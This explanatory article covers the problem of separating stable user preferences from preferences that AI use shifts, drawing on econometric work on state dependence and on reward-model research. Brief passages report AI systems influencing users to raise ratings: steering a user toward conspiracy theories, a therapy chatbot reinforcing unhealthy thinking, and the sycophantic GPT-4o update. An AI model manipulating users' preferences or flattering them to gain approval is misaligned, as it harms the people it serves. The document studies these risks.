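# Separating stable user preferences from preferences that AI interaction changes

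## Two explanations for the same feedback record

A preference is a person's ranking of the options open to them, such as different answers or assistants. Companies and researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from records of what people chose, clicked or rated. This inference gets harder when the options can also change the people who use them. For example, someone may prefer friendly chatbots after talking to one every evening for a month. Their record would look the same whether they liked friendly chatbots from the start, which would also explain why they kept coming back, or developed the preference through those conversations.

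Economists studied this problem long before chatbots. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, noted a pattern in data on accidents, employment and unemployment, where people who have experienced an event are more likely than others to experience it again. He offered two explanations. The experience may change the preferences, prices or constraints that govern later choices, so that the same person would have acted differently without it. Econometricians call this effect of a person's past choices or experiences on the present choice *state dependence*. Alternatively, people may have already differed in unmeasured ways that made some of them more likely to experience the event both times. They call these differences between people *heterogeneity*.

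In feedback on AI systems, a *stable type* is a lasting difference between people in what they prefer. It exists before the interaction, and the data usually don't record it. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person prefers that the interaction causes.

Heckman used urns to illustrate the possible explanations. Each person draws balls from their own urn, and a red ball means that the event happens. If the urns differ in their mix of red and black and never change, the population consists of stable types. If all urns start alike and every red draw adds more red balls, each event makes later events more likely. In a third version, someone swaps part of each urn's contents at random after every draw, whatever its colour. Preferences then change over time, but the interaction doesn't cause the change, so this is not a preference shift. An example is a user who wants brisk answers during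 an exam week and chatty ones afterwards.

### How feedback reaches an AI system

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often ask annotators to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people tend to find this easier than writing an ideal answer. Each pick is a *preference label*, and so is a score that a person gives to a single response. The developers use the labels to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people will like the response. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model.

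Ordinary users also supply labels. OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, a model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI also used the thumbs data as an extra reward signal in training.

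Usage logs contain unsolicited feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in existing chat data. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% retried an earlier request with a correction or clarification, 5% repeated it with nothing new, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback. Much of the evidence of user preferences in a log therefore comes from replies to something the system has just written, so the system partly shaped that evidence.

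A log can also be used to build a *user model*, the stored or inferred description of one person that a system uses to adapt its responses. ChatGPT's memory of a user is a user model written in words, but others are harder to read. For *UPSHIFT* (2026), researchers built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles and had each one talk with a Qwen3 language model that could not see the profile. They extracted a "preference direction" for each user from these conversations and used it to push the model's later responses one way or the other. Each simulated user acted from a given profile, so the target was in effect a stable type by construction, whereas logs from real people may not reflect a stable type.

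### The Bradley–Terry formula

Researchers usually turn pairwise choices into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored response a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 0.90. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which it does by minimizing a loss function. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out a loss in which each label adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose. If the model gave one response a probability of 0.9, the label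 adds about 0.11 when the person chose that response and 2.30 when they chose the other. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

The score r(A) depends on the prompt and the response, but not on who judged or when, so the formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores that stays constant over time. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model treats every annotator as having the same preference mechanism, and that its estimates can go wrong when annotators differ. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object to the assumption that scores stay constant, since people's preferences change and AI systems may be among the causes. Stable types violate the first assumption and preference shifts the second, so a developer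 who fits a single set of scores to the labels will not see either one in the result.

### What can pass for a preference shift

The formula already includes noise. When one response leads by 2.2, a rater still picks the other response 10% of the time. If that rater answers the same question twice, the two answers will differ 18% of the time, even if the rater's taste hasn't changed. In *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, de Paula and Tamer (2026) define a stable type as a stable probability of choosing, so a person of a stable type need not always make the same choice. They note that people who state their own chances of taking a job or buying a service often give figures strictly between 0% and 100%.

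The amount of noise in a rater's choices can also change. Some reward models multiply the score difference by a reliability parameter for each rater. If that parameter halves, as it might when a rater is tired, someone who picked the better response 90% of the time now picks it 75% of the time, even though their ranking of the responses hasn't changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) therefore sorts participants by both the stability of their responses and the stability of the preference model behind them, and treats people with unstable responses but a stable model as a separate group.

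A *belief update* is harder to tell from a preference shift. It changes what a person thinks an option is like, and can change her choices without changing her tastes. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human or with an AI. On average, they expected the human to be more supportive but also more judgmental. A person who has always wanted a supportive listener, but expected an AI to be a poor one, may switch to an AI after one good conversation even though what she wants has not changed. Carroll and colleagues group preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state" because all of them affect how a person evaluates what a system does. That is enough for their purposes, but knowing that this state changed is not enough to determine which part changed.

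Better information can also move people in opposite directions. In de Paula and Tamer's model, information that reduces a person's errors of perception makes them more likely to choose the option they already lean toward. If these errors follow the bell-shaped curve behind the Bradley–Terry formula and shrink by half, someone who chose an option 60% of the time will choose it 69% of the time, and someone who chose it 40% of the time will choose it 31% of the time. Their average stays at 50%, so an analyst who looked only at averages would see no effect.

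Numerical ratings can also change because a user starts using the scale differently. Suppose a user gives two answers an 8 and a 6 in the first week, then gives the same answers a 6 and a 4 a month later because he has since seen better answers and now saves his high marks for those. His ranking of the two answers and the gap between their scores stay the same. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because a shift that affects both scores equally cancels when one is subtracted from the other, but they are as open to noise and new beliefs as ratings are. *Rater drift* means any change over time in how the same rater judges the same material, whatever its cause.

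Averages can also move when no individual changes. If users who dislike an assistant stop using it, the mean rating among the remaining users goes up. This is an example of *selection*, in which different types of people end up with different systems or content, either because they choose them or because a system assigns them.

### One table, two accounts

Suppose a company offers a warm assistant and a plain one, and lets every user choose between them each week for two weeks. Here are two accounts of what its users are like.

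Under the "types" account, half of the users pick the warm assistant with probability 0.9 each week, and the other half pick it with probability 0.1. Using an assistant does not change these probabilities. The share who pick warm twice is ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41. The share who pick warm and then plain is ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Under the "shift" account, all users start out alike and pick each assistant with probability 0.5. Using an assistant then makes them more likely to pick it again, so they repeat their last choice with probability 0.82. The share who pick warm twice is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, and the share who pick warm and then plain is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. The remaining cells follow by symmetry, and both accounts give the same table.

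| | Second choice: warm | Second choice: plain |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: warm | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First choice: plain | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Data from a million users would let the company estimate the four numbers very precisely, but both explanations would still fit them. This is a failure of *identification*, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not settle the question under the stated assumptions. A third week of choices would begin to separate these two specific models, but only with assumptions about how choices follow one another.

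The shift account can match the types account for any value of p, the probability that the types choose their favourite. It produces the same table when the repeat probability is p² + (1 − p)². If half of the users followed the types account and half followed the shift account, the table would again be 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41.

An analyst's conclusion therefore depends on the analyst's assumptions. Users who picked warm in the first week later pick warm 82% of the time, compared with 18% for those who picked plain, a gap of 64 percentage points. An analyst who assumes that users are alike will attribute this gap to experience. Heckman warned against the same error in regressions that pool people without allowing for their individual differences. These regressions attribute to the past choice the effect of whatever led the person to make it.

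It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake the effects of past choices for stable differences between users. De Paula and Tamer show how to compute, from two periods, the share of variation in choices that comes from lasting differences between people. For this table the computed share is 0.64, which is correct if the types account is true. But the result is also 0.64 if the shift account is true, even though users then had no differences to begin with. Their method assumes that past choices do not affect present ones, and they acknowledge that when this assumption fails, the method will attribute the resulting persistence to stable types.

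### Assigning the first assistant by chance

If the company randomly assigns each user an assistant in the first week and lets everyone choose freely in the second, the two explanations no longer predict the same second-week choices.

| First assistant, by coin toss | Types: share choosing warm afterwards | Shift: share choosing warm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50% | 82% |
| Plain | 50% | 18% |

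Under the types account, the whole gap arose because users chose their first assistant themselves, and 90% of those who started with the warm one already liked warmth. Assigning the first assistant by coin toss puts equal numbers of both types in each group, so the share choosing warm afterwards is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 50% in both. Under the shift account, there are no types to balance, and the gap remains because the experience still changes each group's preferences. If half the population fits each account, the shares are 66% and 34%, so in this example the size of the gap also measures how much of the population fits each account.

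This is the basic argument for *random assignment*, deciding by chance which system or content each person receives so that stable types are balanced on average across groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the same reasoning to preference labels. People often write the prompts whose responses they then judge. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and may also like such answers more than other users would. A reward model trained on their labels may then predict that people in general like technical detail. Assigning prompts at random removes the link between who judges and what they judge, but differences between judges still affect the labels.

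The prediction of 82% and 18% assumes that using an assigned assistant affects preferences in the same way as using a chosen one. But people might grow attached to an assistant because they picked it, and not to one assigned by a coin toss. The trial would then show 50% in both groups even though ordinary use does shift preferences. Shi and colleagues found evidence for this concern in experiments where people chose a human or an AI partner before being randomly assigned one. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as superior. However, talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

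A gap in the trial would also not show that tastes had changed, only that the experience affected later choices. A change in beliefs alone could have that effect. So could convenience, if users had learned to use one assistant and did not want to start over with another.

Companies already assign users to different versions of a model in A/B tests, normally at random. If they compare how much each group likes its version, they learn which version people like better at the time. But to find out whether using a version changes what people want, they would have to offer both groups the same choice afterwards.

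### What depends on the answer

If the types account is right, the data reflect stable preferences that the company can serve. Half of its users want warmth, half do not, and a user model that notes "prefers warm" after one choice is correct about nine times in ten. If the shift account is right, that note partly reflects which assistant the user encountered first. A system that acts on the note will respond more warmly, which will strengthen the user's taste for warmth and produce more feedback that seems to confirm the note.

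Economists had a similar dispute about unemployment, and Heckman used it to show that the distinction has practical consequences. The same employment histories can be explained in two ways. If being out of work makes people more likely to be out of work later, a short-term policy that keeps them employed will lower unemployment in the long run. But the policy will have no lasting effect if people simply differ in how prone they are to unemployment.

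An AI system may also get higher ratings by changing a user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values the first exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a believer, and he then values each further exposure at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will do best by exposing him every time. Training only on initial preferences does not always solve the problem. A therapy chatbot that optimised what a client endorsed on the first day might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. It is hard to see how anyone could decide which preference a system ought to serve without some idea of whether the preference shifted, though knowing that does not settle the choice.

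The April 2025 update to GPT‑4o shows why the remedy depends on which explanation is right. The update made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and that users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This correction makes sense if users' tastes are stable and a quick thumbs-up measures them poorly. But if using the model changes what users like, their long-term satisfaction partly reflects the model's influence. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under weak conditions, a system that maximises users' ratings over a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to influence users, and that shortening the horizon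 can create other kinds of incentives.

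## Repeated brand purchases: telling habit from taste without an experiment

Marketing researchers face this problem with supermarket records. A household that bought Heinz ketchup last time is more likely than other households to buy Heinz next time. The household may always have liked Heinz, or buying it may have formed a habit. Nobody randomly assigned these households their first bottle, so researchers have to infer the answer from the purchases themselves.

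Heckman traced the problem to research on accident-prone people in the 1940s and 1950s. Some researchers had counted each person's accidents to try to find out whether one accident makes the next more likely. Heckman credited Bates and Neyman (1951) with showing that counts are not enough to answer this question and that it requires each person's history, event by event.

### What a third choice adds

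The warm and plain assistants show why. Their two-week table fitted both accounts equally well, but a third week of choices separates them.

| Choices in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | Types account | Shift account |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, warm, warm | 0.3650 | 0.3362 |
| Warm, warm, plain | 0.0450 | 0.0738 |
| Warm, plain, warm | 0.0450 | 0.0162 |
| Warm, plain, plain | 0.0450 | 0.0738 |

The four sequences that start with a plain choice mirror these. Under the types account, someone who likes warmth picks warm, warm, plain with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, and warm, plain, warm with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9. These are equal because only the order of the factors differs. The same is true for someone who dislikes warmth, and so for any mix of the two types. Under the shift account, the first sequence has one repeat and one switch, which gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.18, while the second has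 two switches, which gives 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.18. An analyst who only counted choices would miss this difference, because both sequences contain two warm choices.

If a log contains many more users with the sequence warm-warm-plain than with warm-plain-warm, fixed choice probabilities cannot explain the difference. But its size is hard to interpret, because users may differ in taste and form habits. For any one person, the ratio of the two sequences' probabilities is the chance of picking warm after warm divided by the chance of picking warm after plain. Suppose that using the warm assistant doubles everyone's odds of picking it again. Someone who would otherwise pick it 5% of the time now picks it 9.5% of the time, a ratio of 1.9. Someone who would otherwise pick it 90% of the time now picks it 94.7% of the time, a ratio of 1.05. The ratio in the pooled log therefore depends on the mix of tastes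 as well as the habit.

### Cancelling the personal constant

A fourth choice removes this dependence, provided that choices follow the logistic curve behind the Bradley–Terry formula. Let y be 1 in a week when a person picks warm and 0 when she picks plain. The model is

P(y this week = 1) = exp(α + γ × y last week) / [1 + exp(α + γ × y last week)].

Here α is her lasting lean towards warmth, a constant that can take any value for each person. The weight γ measures how much last week's choice matters, and is zero if it doesn't. The remaining randomness comes from a shock that is independent from week to week. Her odds of picking warm are exp(α + γ) after a warm week and exp(α) after a plain one.

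Now take only the people whose first choice was 1, whose last choice was 0, and who picked 1 exactly once in between. Their sequence is either 1100 or 1010. Write p for a person's chance of picking warm after warm, and q for her chance of picking warm after plain. Given the first choice, the probabilities of the two sequences are

1100: p × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

1010: (1 − p) × q × (1 − p).

Dividing the first by the second gives

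[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)] = exp(α + γ) / exp(α) = exp(γ).

People differ in p and q, but this ratio is the same for all of them because α cancels. The chance of the first choice also cancels, since both sequences begin with the same choice. The ratio in the whole group is therefore exp(γ), whatever the mix of tastes. If 300 people chose 1100 and 150 chose 1010, the ratio is 2 and γ is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The standard error is 0.1, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.89.

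The sequences 0011 and 0101 have the same ratio, so people who started with plain provide a second estimate. The comparison leaves out all other four-week sequences. Someone who picked warm four times in a row may strongly prefer it or may have formed a habit, and we can't tell which from her record.

In the running example, the types account gives 1100 and 1010 the same probability, 0.0081, so γ is zero. The shift account gives them 0.0605 and 0.0029, a ratio of about 21, so γ is about 3.

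Economists have known how to recover γ since work by Gary Chamberlain in 1985. But γ describes a change in odds, and a developer would rather know how many people choose differently because of what they used last. Many economists believed that a short record could not give this average effect, because it depends on how tastes are distributed. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that it can. For one person, the effect is p − q, which in this model equals [exp(γ) − 1] × (1 − p) × q. The last two factors are her chances of switching away from warm and of switching to it. The population average is therefore

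[exp(γ) − 1] × (share choosing 0, 1, 0 + share choosing 1, 0, 1).

Under the shift account this is 19.75 × (0.0162 + 0.0162) = 0.64, the same gap of 64 percentage points that the coin-toss trial would produce. The two agree because Aguirregabiria and Carro define the average effect as the difference between two groups randomly assigned to different choices in the previous period. If the model's assumptions hold, we can calculate the trial's result from a log of free choices without running the trial.

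### What happens if the analyst guesses the types

A simpler approach is to assume a distribution of tastes, such as two types of user, and estimate habit and taste together. Aguirregabiria and Carro tested this on simulated people with habits they had assigned. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 people, each making four choices, with γ equal to 1 and tastes that varied widely along a continuous range.

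| Assumption about tastes | Average estimate of γ (true value 1.00) | Average estimate of the effect (true value 0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alike | 3.25 | 0.66 |
| There are two types | 1.49 | 0.21 |
| None (conditional comparison) | 1.01 | 0.12 |

Allowing for two types of people removed most of the error, but the estimated effect was still nearly twice the true one because the model counted the remaining differences between people as habit. In another set of simulations, people tended to switch away from their last choice, with a true average effect of −0.11. Treating everyone as alike gave an estimate of +0.40, which wrongly indicated habit instead of variety-seeking.

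The conditional comparison is less precise because it uses fewer people. Its estimates of the 0.11 effect had a standard deviation of 0.05 across samples, about three times that of the method that assumed everyone was alike.

Heckman found a similar exaggeration in survey data on the employment of married women. For women aged 45 to 59, a model that ignored unmeasured differences estimated the effect of recent work on present employment at 1.46. When he allowed for those differences, the estimate fell to 0.136.

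### Ketchup in Sioux Falls

Aguirregabiria and Carro then applied their method to supermarket scanner records from Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The records cover 9,562 ketchup purchases by 996 households that bought it regularly, over 123 weeks from mid-1986 to mid-1988. They could choose Heinz, Hunt's, Del Monte or a store brand. In the model, each household has its own constant taste for each brand, and buying a brand adds a habit weight, which differs by brand, to its appeal at the next purchase. The estimates below use runs of six consecutive purchases.

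| Brand | Share of all purchases | Share of the brand's buyers who bought it again next time | Predicted share if every household had bought it last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 66.7% | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| Hunt's | 15.6% | 32.3% | 17.5% |
| Del Monte | 12.2% | 34.1% | 13.2% |
| Store brand | 5.5% | 27.2% | 7.4% |

The store brand is the clearest example of how the method works. It accounts for 5.5% of purchases, but households that have just bought it buy it again 27.2% of the time. The model predicts that if every household's last purchase were switched to the store brand, its share of next purchases would be only 7.4%, whereas it would be close to 27% if habit explained all the repeat buying. Habit explains about 2 of the 22 percentage points between 5.5% and 27.2%, and the other 20 reflect which households buy the store brand in the first place. Across the four brands, habit explains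 between 5% and 11% of the extra repeat buying, or between 3% and 14% when the analysis uses runs of eight purchases.

The evidence that these households formed any habit is mixed. The estimated habit weight is 0.23 for Hunt's (standard error 0.06) and 0.32 for the store brand (0.12). Aguirregabiria and Carro describe all the weights as significantly above zero, but Del Monte's is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.07, too small to be significant by the usual two-sided test. None of the four average effects is at least two standard errors from zero in runs of six purchases, but the effects for Hunt's and the store brand reach that level in runs of eight.

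Some of the model's simplifications could also affect these results. It fixes the habit weight for Heinz at zero as a reference point. With four brands, this is more than a choice of units because it assumes that buying Heinz doesn't make Heinz more appealing, so the small figure for Heinz is less reliable than the others. The model also leaves out prices, although the supermarkets ran promotions. A long promotion on Hunt's could lead a household to buy it twice in a row, which would look like habit. A short promotion could hide a real habit by getting a household to switch brands and then switch back.

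Earlier studies with similar data, including one by Michael Keane in 1997, assumed a particular distribution of tastes and attributed more of the persistence to habit. In the simulations, assuming the wrong distribution can inflate the estimated effect of habit. This may explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it happened in the earlier studies.

Habits were weak among these ketchup buyers but may be stronger among chatbot users. Half of the households bought ketchup eight times or fewer in 123 weeks, so a typical household went about 15 weeks between purchases. A person who talks to an assistant every evening has far more chances to get used to it.

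### Choices made before the records begin

The Sioux Falls records start in 1986, but the households had already been buying ketchup for years. Their first recorded purchases therefore depend on both their tastes and any habits they had formed. Economists call this the *initial conditions problem*. An analyst who ignores it by assuming that people with different first choices have the same mix of tastes will again mistake taste for habit.

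The conditional comparison avoids this error because it only compares people who made the same first choice, so the researcher doesn't need to know why they made it. Heckman's method did require this information. A proper solution would generally have required each woman's full work history, which his survey did not contain, so he predicted how much each woman had worked before the survey began, using facts such as her education, her region and her parents' schooling, and added the prediction to his model.

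Cancelling out the personal constant doesn't explain where it came from. In the urn where every red draw adds more red balls, everyone starts with the same mix, and early draws change it a lot. Suppose the records begin after fifty draws. By then the urns differ widely, and one more draw hardly changes the mix. An analyst who looked at the next four draws would find large, lasting differences between people and almost no effect of the latest draw, even though earlier draws had created all of those differences.

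The "taste" that explains most repeat buying of ketchup is therefore taste as it stood in 1986, which years of shopping may already have changed. A log that starts in a user's second year with a chatbot has the same problem. To measure a stable type, the log would have to start with the user's first conversation.

### Tastes that change on their own

The conditional comparison also assumes that α stays constant over the period the records cover, and that each shock is independent of the one before. If either assumption fails, people may seem to form habits when they don't.

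Suppose each user is in either a warm mood or a plain mood. In a warm mood she picks the warm assistant 90% of the time, and in a plain mood 10% of the time. Her mood has a 10% chance of changing each week, regardless of which assistant she uses. The sequences 1100 and 1010 then have probabilities of 0.0392 and 0.0136. An analyst would find a ratio of 2.9, estimate γ as 1.06, and report that using the warm assistant nearly triples the odds of choosing it again, when it actually has no effect. Shocks that last for more than one choice, such as a stressful fortnight, cause the same error because they act like short-lived tastes.

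A longer log won't always reveal the mistake. If users always follow their mood, and the mood changes with probability 0.18 each week, every sequence of every length has the same probability as under the shift account, so no record of free choices could distinguish the two. The coin-toss trial could distinguish them. Under the mood account, assigning users an assistant would not affect their mood, and half of each group would pick the warm assistant the following week.

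Heckman's employment data probably show how slowly changing influences can look like habit. Among 332 married women who were aged 30 to 44 in 1968, 24 worked in 1968 and 1969 but not in 1970, while only 5 worked in 1968, stopped in 1969 and worked again in 1970. If each woman had a fixed chance of working, these numbers should be about equal, so the order test rejects fixed types. But Heckman's fuller model, which allowed for children, family income and unmeasured influences that drift over time, gave little evidence that recent work affected these women's present employment. Removing recent work from the model hardly worsened the fit. The unmeasured influences had a correlation of more than 0.8 from one year to the next, strong enough to produce long runs of work or non-work even without habit.

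He found evidence of state dependence among the older women, but he warned that it was strong only if one also assumed that the spread of the unmeasured influences stayed constant over time.

Outside events, such as a temporary discount, can sometimes help tell habit from taste. Suppose Hunt's was on sale last month and is now back at full price. If tastes only drift on their own, last month's discount should not affect what people buy today. If the discount got people to try Hunt's and trying it created a habit, sales should stay higher for a while. An analyst would have to check whether shoppers stocked up during the sale, since that would lower sales afterward. This kind of evidence is close to an experiment because something other than taste changed what people bought.

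### When past choices change what people see

The way an app displays its options can also produce repeat choices. Suppose every user likes both assistants equally, the app lists last week's assistant first, and people pick whatever comes first 82% of the time. The log will match the shift account, although nobody's preferences have changed. The coin-toss trial would give the same misleading result, with shares of 82% and 18%, unless the company kept the list order constant or randomised it.

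Shin (2026), in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, studies what a researcher can learn when displays respond to choices in this way. The model has a constant for each person, a weight on the person's last choice and a weight on what the person is shown. Each display may depend on the previous display and the person's previous choice. This dependence may differ from person to person, in ways that the researcher doesn't know and that may be related to taste.

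Shin proves that a researcher can still recover the weight on the last choice from a starting choice and the three that follow. The researcher has to compare people who picked warm equally often and whose histories contain each combination of display, choice and next display equally often. In an example based on Shin's, two users start with the plain assistant, and the app then lists the warm one first every week. One user then picks plain, warm, warm, and the other picks warm, plain, warm. These histories meet both conditions and differ only in order, so comparing how often each occurs shows how much the last choice matters.

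The same method can't recover the weight on the display, however long the log is. Two histories that match in these respects also have the same number of times the person picked warm when the app listed it first, so there is no difference to compare. Shin uses a simpler model without the last choice to show that a researcher needs a further assumption to recover the effect of the display, whatever the method. Shin offers two, one about how the display responds to choices and one about the starting point.

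A company that records its displays may be able to measure how much the last choice matters in itself, but not how strongly its displays influence users. If it doesn't record them, its estimate of γ will combine both effects.

### What feedback data would need

To apply the order test to an AI system, a researcher needs at least three choices from the same identified person, recorded in order, and at least four to estimate γ. A file of preference labels without rater identities or dates can't be used for either purpose. An account shared by family members doesn't work well, because two people with opposite tastes can look like one person who keeps switching.

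The choices also have to be comparable. Ketchup buyers faced the same four brands each time, but people who rate AI responses usually see a new prompt and two new responses. Someone who prefers a warm reply about a bereavement and a plain one about a spreadsheet has not changed her preferences. A researcher could ask the same kind of question at regular intervals. Another option is to record whether the person picked the warmer response each time, but this only works if the gap in warmth between the two responses stays similar.

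Updates to the assistants create another problem. If the company improves the warm assistant in the third week, more people will pick it that week, whatever they used before. This makes 1010 more common relative to 1100 among people who started with warm, which looks like switching, and 0011 more common relative to 0101 among people who started with plain, which looks like habit. A real habit would make 1100 more common relative to 1010 and 0011 more common relative to 0101, so an analyst who finds that the two comparisons point in opposite directions should suspect an update before concluding anything about users.

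The log would also have to be large, because people with strong tastes rarely switch. Under the types account, only 3.2% of users produce one of the four informative sequences. A company with 1,000 users would have about 32 such users, and its estimate of γ would have a margin of error of about 0.69. Even if the company found no sign of habit, it couldn't rule out one that nearly doubles the odds of choosing the same assistant again.

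## Preference labels from many raters: what hidden types do to one reward model

Developers often train a reward model on one file of anonymous, undated labels from many raters, so the order test can't be used. Even if no rater's preferences change and stable types are the only complication, a single reward model can put the responses in the wrong order.

Suppose 70% of raters favour response A over response B by 1 unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, and 30% favour B by 4 units. Raters in the majority pick A 73.1% of the time, and raters in the minority pick it 1.8% of the time. A therefore wins 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 51.7% of comparisons, and a single Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 0.07 units. But average utility, the mean of the scores that individual raters would give, favours B by half a unit, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

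The error arises because a rater's chance of picking her favourite levels off as her preference gets stronger. A preference four times as strong raises that chance only from 73% to 98%, so the labels mostly reflect how many raters prefer each option rather than how strongly they prefer it.

### Why the fitted scores follow a vote

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's type. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited labels for randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a term from voting. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the alternatives.

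With only two responses, the Borda winner is the one that wins more comparisons, but with more than two, the result also depends on which other responses are included. Suppose raters choose without noise, 70% of them rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and the other 30% rank them B, C, D, A. A beats each of the others 70% of the time. B beats A only 30% of the time, but it always beats C and D, so its average is 77% and the model ranks it first. If the developer had compared only A and B, the model would have ranked A first. Adding C and D reverses the order of A and B, even though every rater considers C and D worse than B and no rater's preference between A and B has changed.

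The mix of raters matters just as much. If the share favouring A in the first example falls from 70% to 65%, A wins 48.1% of comparisons and the model ranks B first. A developer who retrained the model every month might conclude that raters were starting to prefer B, even if the only change was that a few of A's supporters had stopped rating.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile when each rater ranks the responses from worst to best. A rater who badly needs one response can do no more than rank it first. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for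 the majority but deprives low-income students of information they need to pay for college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores can rank responses differently from average utility even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. They also show that the ranking is correct when, roughly, raters' deviations from the average score are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response. The 70/30 example violates this condition because the majority's preference is mild and the minority's is strong.

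*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labels directly, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO still follows the Borda count.

Average utility is not obviously the better target, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Leads are also hard to compare across raters, because the Bradley–Terry scale measures each lead against the noise in that person's choices. A rater who picks B 98% of the time may care intensely, or may just choose more carefully than others do. Adding up leads across raters assumes that she cares more.

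### What one label per rater leaves open

A developer cannot work out the mix of rater types from the labels if each rater gives only one anonymous label, as three populations show.

| Raters | A wins | Average utility | Same rater picks A twice out of two | Same rater picks A three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% favour A by 1, 30% favour B by 4 | 51.7% | B leads by 0.50 | 37% | 27% |
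| Everyone favours A by 0.07 | 51.7% | A leads by 0.07 | 27% | 14% |
| 30% favour A by 4, 70% favour B by about 0.76 | 51.7% | A leads by about 0.67 | 36% | 31% |

The developer sees only the 51.7%, which fits all three rows. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), anonymous binary labels identify which way the raters lean overall. But if two accounts of the raters imply the same labels on each question, collecting labels on more questions won't distinguish them.

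With an extra assumption, a reward model can still flag responses that raters may disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each response's single score with a distribution of scores, for example a bell curve with its own mean and spread. The chance that response A beats response B is then the chance that a draw from A's curve exceeds a separate draw from B's. A response that some raters love and others hate will sometimes lose to weak responses and sometimes beat strong ones, so a wide spread fits its results better than a narrow one.

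The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one half, raters had picked the more helpful response, and in the other, the more harmless one. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses rather than from hidden context. When they modeled each response's score as a bell curve, this share was 0.89 for the helpful half and 0.77 for the harmless half, but 0.53 when they merged the halves without recording which was which. Even the separate halves fell short of 1, so a developer would need a comparable dataset to judge whether a value was low.

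Merging the halves also made the reward model less safe. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmless half. However, the harmless-only model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried scoring each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalises disagreement. In the version that did best, this cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

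A wide spread does not show whether the disagreement comes from two types of rater or from one rater whose answers vary from day to day.

### Several answers from the same rater

The last two columns of the table show why it helps to know which labels came from the same person. If all raters are alike, 27% will pick A both times when they judge the pair twice. If they follow the 70/30 mix, 37% will, because a rater who picked A once probably belongs to the majority. The first and third rows barely differ with two labels per rater, but with three the gap widens to 27% against 31%.

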